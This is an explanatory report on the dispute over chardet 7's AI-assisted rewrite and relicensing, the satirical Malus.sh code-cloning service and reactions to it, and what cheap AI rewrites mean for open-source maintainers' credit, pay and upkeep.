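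Blanchard argues that chardet 7 does not. The old version ran dozens of detectors side by side, each updating its own score as the text came in. The new one has 12 steps, and each step either gives an answer or shortens the list of possible encodings. Blanchard compares this with detectors from Google, IBM and Firefox, and concludes that people who work on the problem tend to arrive at similar methods. He is not a neutral judge, and he used Claude to help compare the versions, but anyone can check the two designs.

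He did find some overlap using a second plagiarism checker, Copydetect. Both versions count zero bytes to recognise certain encodings, and both contain a table of encodings to treat as equivalent. Blanchard says the problem requires both. That is convincing for the zero bytes, which are an obvious clue, but the table might need a closer look because choosing its entries could involve some judgement.

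Richard Fontana, a lawyer who co-wrote version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, sided with Blanchard on the main question, writing on 27 March that he saw no basis for requiring 7.0.0 to be under the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected expression that survived from the earlier versions, or offered another workable theory of how the release broke the licence. He added that this wasn't legal advice and that he wouldn't have chosen the MIT licence himself.

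Someone could still find a copied passage. But both versions are public, and by then Pilgrim's complaint had drawn hundreds of angry comments, so plenty of people had a reason to look.

Heather Meeker, an open-source licensing lawyer, thinks Fontana is "probably" right about copyright. In *The Chardet Controversy*, she calls the rewrite one of the more conscientious clean-room efforts she has seen, despite Blanchard's history with the code. She suggests that an AI can act as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the person responsible for the new program. That seems generous in this case, since Blanchard filled both roles and Claude had already been exposed to chardet.

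Meeker doubts that many companies will want to do the same just to escape copyleft. A rewrite is in effect a separate version of the project, and somebody has to maintain it and persuade users to trust it, which nearly always costs more than following the licence. Chardet avoided this problem because Blanchard, who rewrote it, was already its maintainer. A company that buys a rewrite from Malus gets the code without a maintainer.

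She also sees the case as an early example of a growing problem. Copyright lasts far longer than most software is useful, and the people who wrote older projects are retiring or dying. They or their heirs may keep control over code that others have maintained for years.

Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open source, took a similar view of the legal risk. In a GitHub comment that Blanchard quotes, Perens advised against rejecting AI-written open-source programs on legal grounds if tests confirm they have little in common with other works. He compared AI to a blender that mixes so much human knowledge that nobody can trace the result to one source.

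Perens sees the larger consequence as economic. He told The Register, a technology news site, that the old economics of writing software were "dead, gone, over, kaput", and compared the change to the arrival of the printing press. If Perens is right on both points, a copyleft licence still protects a program's code but no longer stops people from cheaply making a permissively licensed replacement. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) makes the same point about cost, calling chardet 7.0 the first high-profile case in which this kind of relicensing became practical, whatever the courts decide.

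*You never actually own a project*, an essay about the dispute, sides with Pilgrim against the legal view and argues that using Claude gave Blanchard no right to relicense the code. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends copyleft licences, has not taken a side yet. He is leading an analysis of the case and has promised to publish it, but warned that it would take a long time. Meanwhile, he advised anyone who uses chardet commercially to call their lawyer.

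### Why the name mattered

Much of the anger was about the name. Corbet suggests that far fewer people would have objected if Blanchard had published the same functions as a new package with a name such as "detectchar". ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* is harsher, arguing that independent code should have its own identity and that Blanchard kept the old name because it was valuable. Thousands of projects list chardet as a dependency, and their developers trust it because of its history.

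Releasing the program as the next version of chardet also makes it awkward to argue that it is independent of chardet. The name doesn't make the code a derivative work, since copyright depends on the program's contents, not its name. But it helps explain why people saw the release as a takeover of Pilgrim's project, when they might have ignored a competitor.

Blanchard agrees that a new name would probably have prevented the controversy. He kept the old name so that users would get a faster and more accurate library with their next routine update. With a new package, he would have had to show warnings to everyone who installed the old one, and some projects would never have switched.

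The same convenience meant that projects could receive the new licence without anyone deciding to accept it. If Pilgrim is right, they may now be distributing LGPL code on the wrong terms. In *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade*, Feldroy (2026) describes facing this problem as the maintainer of Cookiecutter, a tool that creates new software projects from templates. Cookiecutter began showing a warning because one of its dependencies required a version of chardet older than 7. Normally Feldroy would have just changed a version number, but the licence dispute had to be thought through first.

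The right to the name is a separate question from copyright, and Meeker treats it as a trademark matter. People use trademarks to judge where a product comes from and what quality to expect. Meeker thinks Blanchard may effectively control the name, because by 2026 chardet's reputation may have owed as much to him as to anyone. The programmer Armin Ronacher, who welcomed the rewrite, saw it as a reason for authors to keep their trademarks instead of relying on licences.

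### The move to 0BSD

In a Fedora mailing list discussion that Beasley (2026) started, Fontana called the MIT licence the "possibly questionable thing" about the release. Code written almost entirely by AI may have no copyright, which would leave nothing to license. Fontana asked Blanchard how much of 7.0.0 a person had written, and Blanchard said basically none of it.

On 24 March Blanchard moved the project to 0BSD, which drops even MIT's notice requirement. According to chardet's changelog, the change also covers all earlier 7.x releases. He had considered declaring the code public domain but worried that this wouldn't work in every country. With 0BSD it makes little practical difference whether he owns the copyright, because he isn't asking users for anything.

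The change to 0BSD doesn't answer Pilgrim's objection. If 7.0.0 is a derivative of the old chardet, Blanchard had no more right to release it under 0BSD than under MIT, which is why Meeker calls the issue a "red herring" on the question of infringement. The change also means that users no longer have to credit Blanchard.

### Where the dispute stands

Blanchard has kept the name and the licence. In August 2026 the documentation still presented chardet 7 as a ground-up rewrite under 0BSD and a direct replacement for earlier versions. Pilgrim does not appear to have sued. Corbet expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim sued, and thought a lawsuit would be expensive and its outcome uncertain.

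Beasley, who packages chardet for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote in March that he could stay on version 6.0.0 for quite a while, but that Fedora would probably face more cases like this one. Unlike Blanchard, chardet-rust's developers built on the new code and put their version back under the LGPL.

The case also came up among developers of the Linux kernel, which is under the GPL. In *LLM based rewrites*, a thread on the Linux kernel mailing list (LKML), one developer linked to Pilgrim's complaint and the FOSDEM talk behind Malus, and asked whether the community's representatives were following the issue. Another promised to raise it at their next meeting, but said they might not be able to do much beyond being aware of it.

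## How developers and the press reacted to Malus.sh

News of Malus spread among developers from 12 March 2026, ten days after Blanchard released the new chardet, and reached the wider technology press about three weeks later. Ayrey and Nolan had made Malus as a parody, but it also worked. Many people who shared the news mentioned only one of these facts, so their readers heard about either a menacing new company or a hoax with no working product.

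### The first two weeks

Besse's *Clean Room as a Service*, posted around 5 March on the forum network Lemmy, had already linked to Malus.sh and to the page for the FOSDEM talk. The post drew seven comments. One commenter couldn't tell whether the site was serious because "every real AI Bro startup reads like satire".

On 12 March, Malus.sh reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where the thread drew well over a hundred comments. One commenter described getting angrier until they reached the testimonial from "Chad Stockholder" of "Profit First LLC". Others learned only from the comments that the site was a parody. One person called Malus a wonderful response to the chardet rewrite, although Ayrey and Nolan had presented Malus a month before the rewrite came out.

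Much of the thread was serious. One commenter compared copyright to a speed limit, arguing that drivers would experience the same law very differently if a machine fined everyone who went one mile per hour over, instead of police stopping a driver now and then. The commenter thought AI rewriting might force a court to consider how much the cost of an act affects its legality. *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source Into the Public Domain* quotes another user, ndiddy, who argued that the labour involved used to deter people from reverse engineering. If the law treats AI as it treats humans, ndiddy wrote, "it means that the barrier is gone". Some replied that legislators should change a law when the cost of enforcing it changes.

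In *MALUS*, a short blog entry published the same day, Willison (2026) called the site "brutal satire" on using AI to remove licences. He had already written about chardet and knew the subject well, but he admitted that it took him a moment to confirm that Malus was a joke.

By 13 March, at least one website had published a completely wrong account of Malus. Hotnews' *Beyond the Firewall* (2026) presents it as a marketing-data platform of the kind advertisers call a "clean room", a protected system where companies can compare customer records without handing them over. The text looks machine-written, as if a language model had started from the slogan "Clean Room as a Service" and made up the rest.

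Lawyers were sharing the link too, and Meeker wrote in *Malus* that she didn't think so many people had ever sent her the same one. She had little patience with the alarm, writing that people had predicted the death of open source with every new trend, including cryptocurrency and software sold as an online service. Copyleft had been declining for two decades before AI coding because authors increasingly chose permissive licences. In her account, the GPL was needed in the 1990s to make large companies share their improvements, but they have since learned that sharing benefits them. Copyright owners also rarely go to court to enforce copyleft.

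Meeker does think one business model, dual licensing, is in danger. A company that uses it publishes its program under the GPL and sells separate terms to customers who can't comply with the GPL. If a customer can get a rewrite for a few dollars, it has less reason to buy those terms. But she notes that few companies still use this model.

She also assumes that nobody would bother to rewrite a permissively licensed package. But the best-known price Malus advertises is for rewriting Lodash, which has an MIT licence, though that may just be part of the joke. In her history, she also writes more about why companies share code than about why unpaid people do.

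On 24 March Plagiarism Today published a legal analysis, whose author admitted to probably spending too much time and energy on a joke. It cited a precedent that a Malus customer could try to use. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court excused Google's copying of an API, the set of function names and formats through which programs call one another. The ruling depended heavily on the facts of that case, but it shows that US courts allow more leeway for copying software than for copying novels.

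The article also considered using the same two-step method on a book, with one AI summarising the story and another writing a new version from the summary. As with fan fiction, the result would be much more likely to infringe, and the records of the process would mainly prove that someone intended to base it on the original. Even so, Plagiarism Today opposed changing the law to let people own ideas, which it called an overcorrection that would do more harm than good.

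### Why people took it for an ordinary company

Some developers didn't realise that Malus was satire. *GPL Violation as a Service* (2026), a blog post of 19 March, answers the site point by point. Its writer suspected sarcasm at first but decided that the site was serious after reading its line about shareholders who hadn't invested "so you could help strangers". The post answers the complaint that open-source software has no guaranteed support by saying that most closed software doesn't either. The writer also recalls finding code from MultiWii, an open-source flight-control project, in a product from the drone maker DJI, and says that nobody ever took DJI to court over it. The post ends by asking people not to use Malus, and a later update says that the site is satirical.

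Visnalize's *The downfall of OSS* (2026), a developer's note dated 26 March, calls Malus an "emerging company" that sells plagiarism and asks whether it is a sign of ethical decline. Hacker News commenters had by then been explaining for two weeks that Malus was satire.

Blanchard best explained the confusion over whether the site was serious. He told 404 Media that he had wondered about it himself at first, since he expected somebody to build such a service "for real eventually". He thought time and money, rather than licences, had always been the main obstacles to rewriting software, and AI had removed most of both. He had just replaced chardet in five days, so he would have found the service quite plausible and only the site's tone odd.

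Unlike most parodies, the site also worked when someone tried to use it. It refused one Hacker News user's list of Python packages, which included an old version of chardet, but it accepted a JavaScript list and showed the user a price and then a real payment page. A reader who checked this way would have concluded that Malus was a business. The jokes were easy to miss too, since many were in the testimonials and the small print, below an opening pitch only a little blunter than real corporate advertising.

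404 Media wrote that people on Hacker News soon recognised the satire. *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source Into the Public Domain* quotes a viewer in the chat for the FOSDEM talk who had found that "pretty much everyone" they showed the site to missed it. Both accounts may be right, since Hacker News readers could look at the comments, while someone whose friend sent them only a link had just the site to go on.

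Others made the opposite mistake of thinking the service wasn't real. Meeker called the website fake and a hoax, reasoning that no real company would be foolish enough to describe its product as "legally distinct". *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source Into the Public Domain* also treats the service as invented. These readers recognized the satire but seem to have assumed that a satirical site couldn't also take orders. Elektroda, an electronics forum, was more accurate in March, when it called Malus a satirical platform and explained the rewriting it offered.

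Even people who knew both facts disagreed about whether to call Malus satire. In a Lemmy thread about 404 Media's story, one commenter argued that it stopped being satire once it provided the service and took money for it. Another compared it to a boss who tells you that you're fired, laughs, and means it. A Hacker News user thought the joke should have stayed at FOSDEM, because outsiders might treat it as a plan. That worry had some basis, since somebody had published the specification for Phalus, the free copy of Malus, by 24 March.

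### The April headlines

The story reached a much larger audience on 1 April through the video game magazine PC Gamer, which had found the talk through the YouTube channel The PrimeTime. The article calls the method technically possible and "seemingly legal", and only later mentions that the researchers were being "a little tongue-in-cheek". Most of it retells the talk, including the complaint that a company affected by a security flaw like the one in Log4j may have to wait for a single volunteer to fix it.

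The writer also answers the question about effort that Ayrey had raised on stage. The writer argues that clean-room copying seemed reasonable partly because it was hard work, and that the same defence doesn't cover AI rewrites because they take only a few prompts.

PC Gamer's article ends with a parable from the AI-generated video that closed the talk. People feed a turkey every day, and it grows more certain that they have its interests at heart, until they slaughter it on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving. The writer interprets the slaughter as the moment when companies clone all open-source software and make it proprietary.

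TechSpot, another technology site, published a similar article. A reader submitted its opening to the news forum Slashdot, where it appeared on 1 April. TechSpot called the talk a "partly-satirical demonstration", as quoted by ZipNada in *AI Can Clone Open-Source Software In Minutes*. The headline omitted this qualification and presented Ayrey and Nolan's own timings as a general fact about AI. TechSpot also described a clean room as a way to work "without accessing the original source code", although the specification writer at Phoenix had read the original code closely. Because of the date, some Slashdot readers dismissed the story as an April Fools' prank.

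Michael Paulson, who presents The PrimeTime under the name ThePrimeagen, said that if Ayrey and Nolan took the site down, somebody else would put it back up and make money from it. According to *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source Into the Public Domain*, he expected a successful version to bring "the death of open source software".

Legal publishers took the technical claims fairly literally. Mondaq's *Can AI Legally Clone Open Source*, which has the same wording as the Marks & Clerk commentary quoted earlier, describes Malus's two language models as Team A and Team B, "and never the twain shall meet". Ayrey and Nolan claim the models are kept separate in this way, but no outsider has been able to check. The commentary is more careful about the law, presenting the escape from the licence as an argument that depends on the second model never receiving the source code.

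On 21 April, 404 Media published the most substantial report, which included interviews with Nolan, Blanchard and two outsiders. Its headline was "This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright". Below the headline, 404 Media explained that Malus was both satirical and functional, as Plagiarism Today had reported four weeks earlier. The headline's legal claim is too strong, because no court has considered code from Malus, and 404 Media itself reported that some people regard everything a language model writes as derivative.

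Meredith Rose, a copyright specialist at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, partly supported the headline. Rose told 404 Media that recreating a package at the press of a button was "kind of wild" but, as far as Rose could tell, technically correct under the law. Rose also said that courts had accepted clean rooms partly because of the labour involved. The decisions described earlier offer little evidence for this, since neither *Baker v. Selden* nor *NEC v. Intel* depended on effort. The other outsider, Mike McQuaid, who develops the package manager Homebrew, objected mainly that a rewrite comes without maintenance.

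The interview with Nolan changed the story's focus. He had been publishing research on open-source communities for over a decade, and developers kept telling him that open source had won because 80 or 90 percent of applications rely on it. Nolan sees that reliance as exploitation. In his view, developers convince themselves they are winning because Google uses their code, then watch friends lose their support when an executive drops a library. He also objected to the belief that an open licence makes software ethical, even when the software ends up in weapons. He hoped Malus would make developers "think critically about their position".

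Later accounts repeated very little of this. Slashdot's *AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright*, published the next day, reprints parts of the article, including Nolan's remark about developers who think they are too special to be laid off. It leaves out his longer criticism and adds no reporting.

Tangermann's *Devious New AI Tool “Clones” Software*, published by Futurism, reuses 404 Media's quotations in a broader case against AI. The article accuses the makers of all the popular AI tools of "pillaging copyrighted material without permission". It also connects Malus to the fear among companies that sell software as an online service that competitors will use AI to build their own versions and make expensive products redundant. That fear had hurt the shares of software companies such as Oracle earlier in the year. The connection was new, but the article offers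 no evidence that Malus had affected any software company.

Open Source For You's *Malus.sh Sparks Open Source Copyright Debate* then shortened the story again. It appears to be based on Futurism's article, because both contain the same mistake about Nolan's job. 404 Media had written that he researches the political economy of open source and works for the United Nations. Tangermann combined these into "United Nations political economy of open source software researcher", and Open Source For You repeated the phrase. Nolan's FOSDEM biography describes him as a software architect.

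Descriptions of Malus's earnings also became less specific. Nolan had told 404 Media that Malus had made "probably hundreds" of dollars. Tangermann wrote that it had "real paying customers" without giving an amount, and Open Source For You called it a real product with paying customers. Both statements are true, but readers would be unlikely to guess from them that the company might have earned less than $1,000. Nolan's criticism of how the industry treats open-source workers became a few words about "economic tensions".

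### The OECD's incident monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, also lists Malus in a public database that sorts news reports about AI into incidents, where AI has caused harm, and hazards, where it might. The OECD's *AI Tools Enable Cloning and Privatization of Open-Source Software, Raising IP Concerns* classes Malus as an incident. An AI system wrote both the summary and the reasons for the classification, and neither mentions satire.

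The entry's summary says Malus is "potentially bypassing" copyright and licence terms, but the explanation of the label says this kind of cloning "directly violates intellectual property rights" and that the harm is "realized and ongoing". The evidence given is that the tool is running and can produce code quickly, which only shows that Malus could do harm. The entry's text doesn't name any package that was cloned or any maintainer who lost anything, so "hazard" would have been a better label.

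The entry also contradicts 404 Media's headline, which says Malus copies software without violating copyright. No court decision supports either claim. A notice on the page says its contents should not be reported as the official views of the OECD or its members, so citing the entry as an OECD finding would be wrong. A measure of AI harm based on the number of incidents in the monitor would still include Malus.

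### What the commenters argued

Slashdot readers left 125 comments on the TechSpot story and 120 on 404 Media's, and the Lemmy thread about the 404 Media story has 66. A few persistent users can account for a large part of a thread. The commenters chose to take part, and many were reacting to a headline or a summary. The threads show which arguments developers make, but not how common each view is among developers at large. They show even less about maintainers, since commenters rarely mention whether they maintain a package.

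Many commenters doubted that Malus was a clean room, usually because the language model had probably been trained on the original code. Under ZipNada's post, one person described a real clean room at a former workplace. No one who had seen the original code, or even opened the finished program in a debugger, was allowed to write any of the clone. A few people could examine the original to settle compatibility questions. They communicated with the programmers only in writing and kept their answers as short as possible, usually yes or no, because everyone expected the notes to end up in court. The commenter doubted that any AI company had been as strict.

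A reader of Slashdot's later story raised an objection that doesn't depend on training. The reader argued that Malus is two compilers, programs that translate code from one form into another. The first turns the original into a very detailed specification and the second turns the specification back into code, so the result is a mechanical translation with no creative thought. The argument is strongest when the first model works from the source code, as it did in the left-pad demonstration on stage, and weaker when the model reads only public documentation, because then it has no program to translate.

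Defenders of the method thought AI could make a clean room easier to prove. One proposed using two computers and moving the specification between them on a USB drive, so that a court could read everything transferred. Someone replied that a proper clean room also needs people between the two sides who understand both the technology and the law and can stop protected details from getting through. A record of the transfer would show a protected detail only after it had crossed.

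Some people approved. "Once code is public, it's just information," one Lemmy user wrote about 404 Media's report, adding that enforcing a licence on a model's output was like trying to own ideas. Another user answered that copyleft is about keeping later versions public, not owning ideas. The first comment also blurs the distinction in *Baker v. Selden* between ideas and their expression, since the text of published code is still under copyright.

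*AI Clean Rooms and Open Source Licensing* (2026), published on C4SIF, a site that opposes copyright, considers it absurd to complain about a way around open-source licences. The piece replies to a question of 13 April and relies on an AI summary of a video. It argues that these licences exist only because copyright does, and that without copyright anyone could use any code and nobody would need an AI to rewrite it. This argument works well enough for permissive licences, but a copyleft licence also makes companies publish their changes. Without copyright, they could take the code and keep their improvements secret.

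Meeker, who wants open source to thrive, also saw some good in cheap rewriting. Companies have spent millions of dollars checking their products for stray pieces of licensed code, sometimes as short as five lines. She would rather see software compete on its usefulness than on the threat of a lawsuit.

Other commenters wanted to use the method on commercial software. One Slashdot reader thought the trade would be fair if AI could also turn proprietary programs into open-source ones. Others hoped it would finish ReactOS, a free operating system that is meant to run Windows programs and has been in development for decades. In the Lemmy thread about 404 Media's story, someone asked for a service called "buenus" that would put proprietary software under the AGPL. *GPL Violation as a Service* makes the same point as a warning that if open-source licences don't matter, closed-source ones don't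 either.

The original code can be difficult to obtain, so several people suggested feeding leaked source code to an AI. A commenter under ZipNada's post replied that knowingly using leaked trade secrets, or reverse-engineering a program in breach of its licence agreement, would taint the specification and everything written from it.

Many commenters doubted that anyone would want the product. In the top joke under Slashdot's story, a reader asked whether to go to the original project or to Malus for support when a Malus clone failed. Others suggested running the process again on the next release. The customer would then get the latest fixes only as long as the original maintainers kept making them, and would have to test a newly written package each time. On Hacker News, one user saw no market because companies that don't pay for the original are unlikely to pay for a copy.

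Meeker imagined a company that wanted to keep its changes to the Linux kernel secret and had an AI rewrite the kernel to escape the GPL. The company would then have to maintain its own version without the community's fixes or a supply of engineers who already knew the code. She cited a Linux Foundation estimate that maintaining private versions of open-source projects takes an average of 5,160 hours of work per release cycle, which costs $258,000. She acknowledged that the kernel is an extreme example. A package the size of left-pad needs almost no upkeep, so her argument is more convincing for large, constantly changing projects than for the small packages that fill most dependency lists.

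The alarmed commenters were worried about the people who write open-source software. One replied to a Hacker News user who had called Malus an unmitigated good, saying that volunteers ask for their licence to be followed in return for their work, and that if companies stop following it, volunteers may leave and nobody will take over from them. Another, who publishes under the AGPL, wrote that they would probably take all their code offline for good if anyone turned their project into an MIT-licensed version.

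## What volunteers fear losing: credit, pay and upkeep

The commenters who feared for volunteers predicted a chain of events. A company would replace a package with an AI-written clone, and the authors' names would disappear from its product. Other users and paying customers would switch too. The maintainers would then hear from fewer people and earn less, so they would do less work or stop, and software that thousands of programs share would slowly decay. The later steps may not happen if an earlier one doesn't.

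### What credit brings a volunteer

An MIT notice alone does little for its author, since it usually sits in a credits file that few people open. A maintainer benefits far more from being known to the people who use the package. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these benefits. Downloads and citations build a reputation that can lead to a job. Someone who reads the documentation may hire the maintainer as a consultant or buy a hosted version. Users also report bugs, and some send fixes.

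Django is a Python framework for building websites. In a forum thread about it, *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??*, one poster worried that fewer visits to the documentation would make the project less attractive to sponsors, who want an audience. The poster had no traffic figures for Django.

Most maintainers have little income to lose. Tidelift, which sells support for open-source packages and pays some of their maintainers, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in mid-2024. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports that the unpaid share was the same as in 2023. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that 44% were unpaid hobbyists who would like some pay and 16% were unpaid hobbyists who wouldn't want any. For 24% of maintainers, the work was an explicit part of a salaried job, and 25%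 received something from donation programmes.

Only 47% of maintainers said they received nothing when the survey let them choose several sources of income, so some who call themselves unpaid hobbyists probably get small sums. The survey also predates the coding agents that made cheap rewrites possible.

Paid maintainers tend to spend more time on their projects. Of those who earned most or all of their income from their projects, 82% worked on them for more than 20 hours a week, while 78% of unpaid hobbyists spent ten hours or less. This doesn't prove that pay causes the extra work, because someone with a full-time maintenance job has the hours by definition. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* lists maintainers' reasons for quitting or considering it: 51% cited lost interest, 44% burnout and 38% too little pay, up from 32% in the previous survey. Pay therefore matters to a growing minority,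 but many maintainers quit or consider quitting for reasons that a clone wouldn't change.

How much a clone hurts a maintainer therefore depends on who switches to it. If a company only downloaded the package and never contacted the maintainer, the maintainer loses little more than a few downloads. The maintainer loses much more if the company's engineers reported bugs or if the company paid for an exception to a copyleft licence.

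Companies were taking open-source code long before AI could rewrite it. O'Nolan (2026) writes in *Open Source in the age of AI* that the newsletter company Substack copied and pasted large pieces of Ghost, the open-source publishing system O'Nolan founded. Ghost has survived the copying. O'Nolan also finds that AI has made the codebase much less work to maintain. That could help a volunteer with ten hours a week more than it helps a company copying the code.

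### A copy without its maintainers

McQuaid, the Homebrew developer, thinks companies that clone a package misunderstand what they are getting. He told 404 Media that open source is "an ongoing relationship" made up of security patches, bug fixes, changes for new platforms and years of experience with the code. A clone copies the package as it was on one day, and nobody understands how it works, watches it for security holes or knows what to do when it breaks. McQuaid called the result "technical debt", the programmers' term for a shortcut that takes more work to fix later.

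A clone called vinext is a good test of this argument. In early 2026 an engineering director at Cloudflare, which runs servers for a large share of the web, used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. The work took about a week and, according to LeadDev, cost $1,100 in AI usage. Cloudflare wanted a version that ran better on its own servers. It was not escaping copyleft or replacing volunteers, because Next.js has an MIT licence and belongs to Vercel, a company with its own paid developers.

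Within days, Vercel's security team had found seven vulnerabilities in vinext, two of them critical. Hacktron, a security company, ran an automated scanner on the code and confirmed 24 problems. One could show a logged-in user's private data to everyone else. *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext*, Hacktron's account by Pedhapati and Jaiswal, explains that most of the tests guiding the AI checked whether features worked. A model that writes code until such tests pass may leave open security holes that none of them covers. PentesterLab (2026) adds that Next.js contains protections its developers added after painful experience and never wrote into a specification.

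So far this supports McQuaid, but Cloudflare kept working on vinext. *Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1* notes that about 20 weeks passed between the announcement and the first beta (a public test release), a better measure of the effort than the famous week. Bleasel (2026) writes in *The value of open source* that version 1.0 has since come out and that Cloudflare now recommends it as the default way to run Next.js on its platform. AI agents check the latest test version of Next.js every day so that vinext can keep up.

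A company willing to pay for upkeep can therefore turn a snapshot into a maintained product. Bleasel points out that the product still relies on the Next.js team, since the agents follow changes that other people make. If many companies did this with volunteer projects, they would all depend on the volunteers' continued work without having to support them.

### Would companies want the clones?

McQuaid's argument gives a reason to doubt the fear it supports. If clones are as bad as McQuaid says, sensible companies will avoid them, and the original developers will keep their users.

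A rewrite can cost a company much more than its purchase price. Malus charges a few dollars for most packages, but Meeker cited an estimate of $258,000 per release cycle for maintaining private versions. Agents can now do some of that work for much less, though somebody still has to decide whether to trust the result.

According to the software consultancy Kapernikov, the average application uses more than 1,100 open-source components. If a company cloned them all and an engineer spent just ten minutes a month maintaining each, the work would take about 183 hours a month, more than one full-time job. For most of those packages, the company's only gain would be not having to include a short notice.

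Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* gives the usual argument against big rewrites, which is that they throw away years of hidden bug fixes and security patches. Its writer has long advised companies against them but, after talking to Cloudflare, thinks agents are changing that rule. LeadDev's article, whose main source is Cloudflare's technology chief, argues that every team should now reconsider what it builds and what it buys, without rebuilding everything. Both articles rely heavily on Cloudflare, which has excellent engineers and a commercial reason to promote its clone.

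Other companies have paid for the developers when they could have copied the code. Bleasel gives the example of Anthropic, which bought Bun, a set of JavaScript tools with an MIT licence and no revenue. OpenAI announced a deal for Astral, which makes popular open-source tools for Python. *IMO*, by the login software company Zitadel, similarly argues that customers pay for someone to take responsibility when a sensitive system fails. Zitadel has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Bun and Astral deals are good evidence that the developers were worth more than a free copy of their work. The deals are less encouraging for the developer of a small date-handling package, whom nobody is likely to buy out.

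Companies may also help when a project they need is about to stop. The maintainer of pgBackRest, a backup tool for the PostgreSQL database, archived the project after thirteen years. *You never actually own a project*, the essay that sided with Pilgrim over chardet, reports that a PostgreSQL support firm then started a temporary copy under the same licence to support its clients. It adds that within days a group of sponsors had come forward so that the maintainer could continue. An AI could have rewritten pgBackRest, but companies that relied on it for their backups preferred to keep the person who understood it.

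The work of maintaining clones makes mass cloning unlikely, but it protects some projects more than others. If a company cloned a tiny package such as left-pad, the author would lose credit but probably not income. Large, fast-changing projects are the safest, for the reason Meeker gave. The programs most at risk are probably those in between, especially copyleft ones whose owners sell license exceptions or a hosted version. A rival with its own engineers can rewrite such a program, publish the result and maintain it, so McQuaid's objection no longer applies. This is close to what Ayrey accuses MongoDB of doing to TruffleHog.

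### Nolan's answer

Nolan thinks companies were already exploiting volunteers before clones appeared, and that open licences helped to hide it. He therefore disagrees with the starting point of the chain, that volunteers have a fair arrangement for clones to spoil. In the interview he predicted that developers would keep saying they were winning while the technology industry "essentially will collapse down upon them".

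The survey gives this view some support. Most of the maintainers were unpaid, and more than two thirds of those would have liked some money. Their licences gave them no right to it, even from the largest companies in the world. On this view, Malus takes away the credit that had made up for the lack of pay.

But "exploitation" is a poor description of the 16% who don't want pay. Many people write software because they need it themselves or enjoy the work, and they publish it because sharing takes little effort. Credit may be the only thing they ask for, so losing it could matter more to them than to someone with a salary. Nolan's diagnosis also doesn't remove the fear, because an arrangement can be bad for volunteers and still keep the software going. The essay that accompanies Malus admits that the commons, the code that everyone shares, would "probably" wither.

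### An economic model of AI use

Koren and colleagues, four economists, tried to work out in January 2026 what AI does to that bargain. Their paper is about vibe coding, in which a person describes a program and an AI agent chooses the packages and writes the code. In their model, the packages stay in use under their own names and licences, and nobody clones them. The model still covers the later steps of the chain, from lost contact with users to a shortage of good packages.

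In the model, a developer first invests in writing a package without knowing how good it will be. After finding out, the developer decides whether to publish it. Publishing takes further work on packaging, documentation and upkeep. Each user brings the developer a small reward, so publishing is worthwhile only if the package attracts enough users. Koren and colleagues include reputation and job offers in this reward, as well as money.

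Users pick a package and then choose whether to use it directly or through an AI. The share who choose AI is

v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

Here ζ (zeta) is how productive AI use is compared with direct use, and θ (theta) is how readily people switch between the two. If the two uses are equally productive, ζ is 1 and half of users choose AI. With θ at 3, one of the paper's two preferred values, AI use has to be about a third more productive than direct use for 70% of users to choose it.

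The decisive assumption is that people who use a package through AI bring its developer nothing, because they don't read the documentation, see the developer's name or find out about the paid version. The average reward per user therefore falls in proportion to the share of direct users, so at 70% AI use it falls by 70%.

AI also makes software cheaper to write, which encourages developers. At the same 70%, however, it cuts the cost by only about 12%, because in the model existing software makes up a third of what goes into new software and human labour makes up the rest. The lost reward easily outweighs this saving. With fewer good packages to build on, new ones then become harder to write, which reduces their number further.

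The paper's formulas and preferred values imply these long-run changes at 70% AI use, with θ at 3:

| Quantity | Change |
|---|---|
| Packages that developers write | −74% |
| Packages that they publish | −70% |
| Average quality of published packages | −5% |
| Cost of writing a new package | +16% |
| Benefit to users | −36% |

The most surprising result is that writing a new package becomes more expensive. AI makes each existing package easier to use, but the loss of so many packages outweighs that benefit.

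The reward per user could fall by only about 11% without reducing the number of developers who write packages. If that reward depended entirely on usage, each AI user would have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user. Koren and colleagues suggest a "Spotify model", in which AI companies record which packages their agents use and pay the maintainers a share of subscription income. They also suggest grants and other funding that doesn't depend on visits.

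If instead only professional developers use AI and their customers still deal with projects directly, the reward stays the same, writing software gets cheaper, and average quality rises. The pessimistic result depends on the assumption that customers lose direct contact with projects, and critics focus on that assumption.

huizhou92, in *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?*, a developer's reply, objects that open source mostly doesn't make its money from user engagement. Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, accepts that the problem is real for companies that advertise in their documentation. Whitacre's complaint is that the paper treats one way of subsidising open source as if it were open source itself, which is a way for communities to develop software. Whitacre worked for the software company Sentry at the time and is involved in two schemes for funding maintainers,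 Open Source Pledge and Open Source Endowment, and discloses both facts.

The model's reward includes reputation, so these objections go too far if they mean that the model is only about sales. But it leaves out people who write tools for their own use and would publish them even if nobody noticed. The survey suggests there are many such people, so the predicted fall in published packages is probably too steep. Koren and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat packages as alike except in quality. In practice, a well-known tool with a busy website has many more direct visitors to lose than an obscure package deep inside other programs.

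No direct estimate existed of how easily one open-source package can replace another, so Koren and colleagues based theirs on research into how the choice of video games affected console sales. The direction of each change in the table is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

Whitacre's main counterexample is OpenClaw, an AI agent that Peter Steinberger built largely by vibe coding. It became the 14th most popular project on GitHub within three months. This shows that AI can help a project succeed, but one success is weak evidence about the number of packages overall, and in the model a few projects already get most of the attention. Whitacre also counts Cloudflare's rebuild of Next.js as a gain, as work that a skilled developer would otherwise never have found time for.

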